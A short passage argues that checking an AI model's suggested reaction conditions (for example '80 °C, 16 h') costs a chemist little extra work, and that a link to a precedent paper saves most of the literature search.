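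Much of this work would also be necessary if the temperature came from a colleague or a paper. The laboratory would still need a risk assessment, and a careful chemist would still monitor the reaction. The extra work in using a model is mostly finding a precedent, which a chemist who started from the literature would already have. If the model gives "80 °C, 16 h" from training alone, the chemist still has to search the literature. A link to the right paper saves most of that time, because the chemist only has to read the procedure, which may take five minutes.
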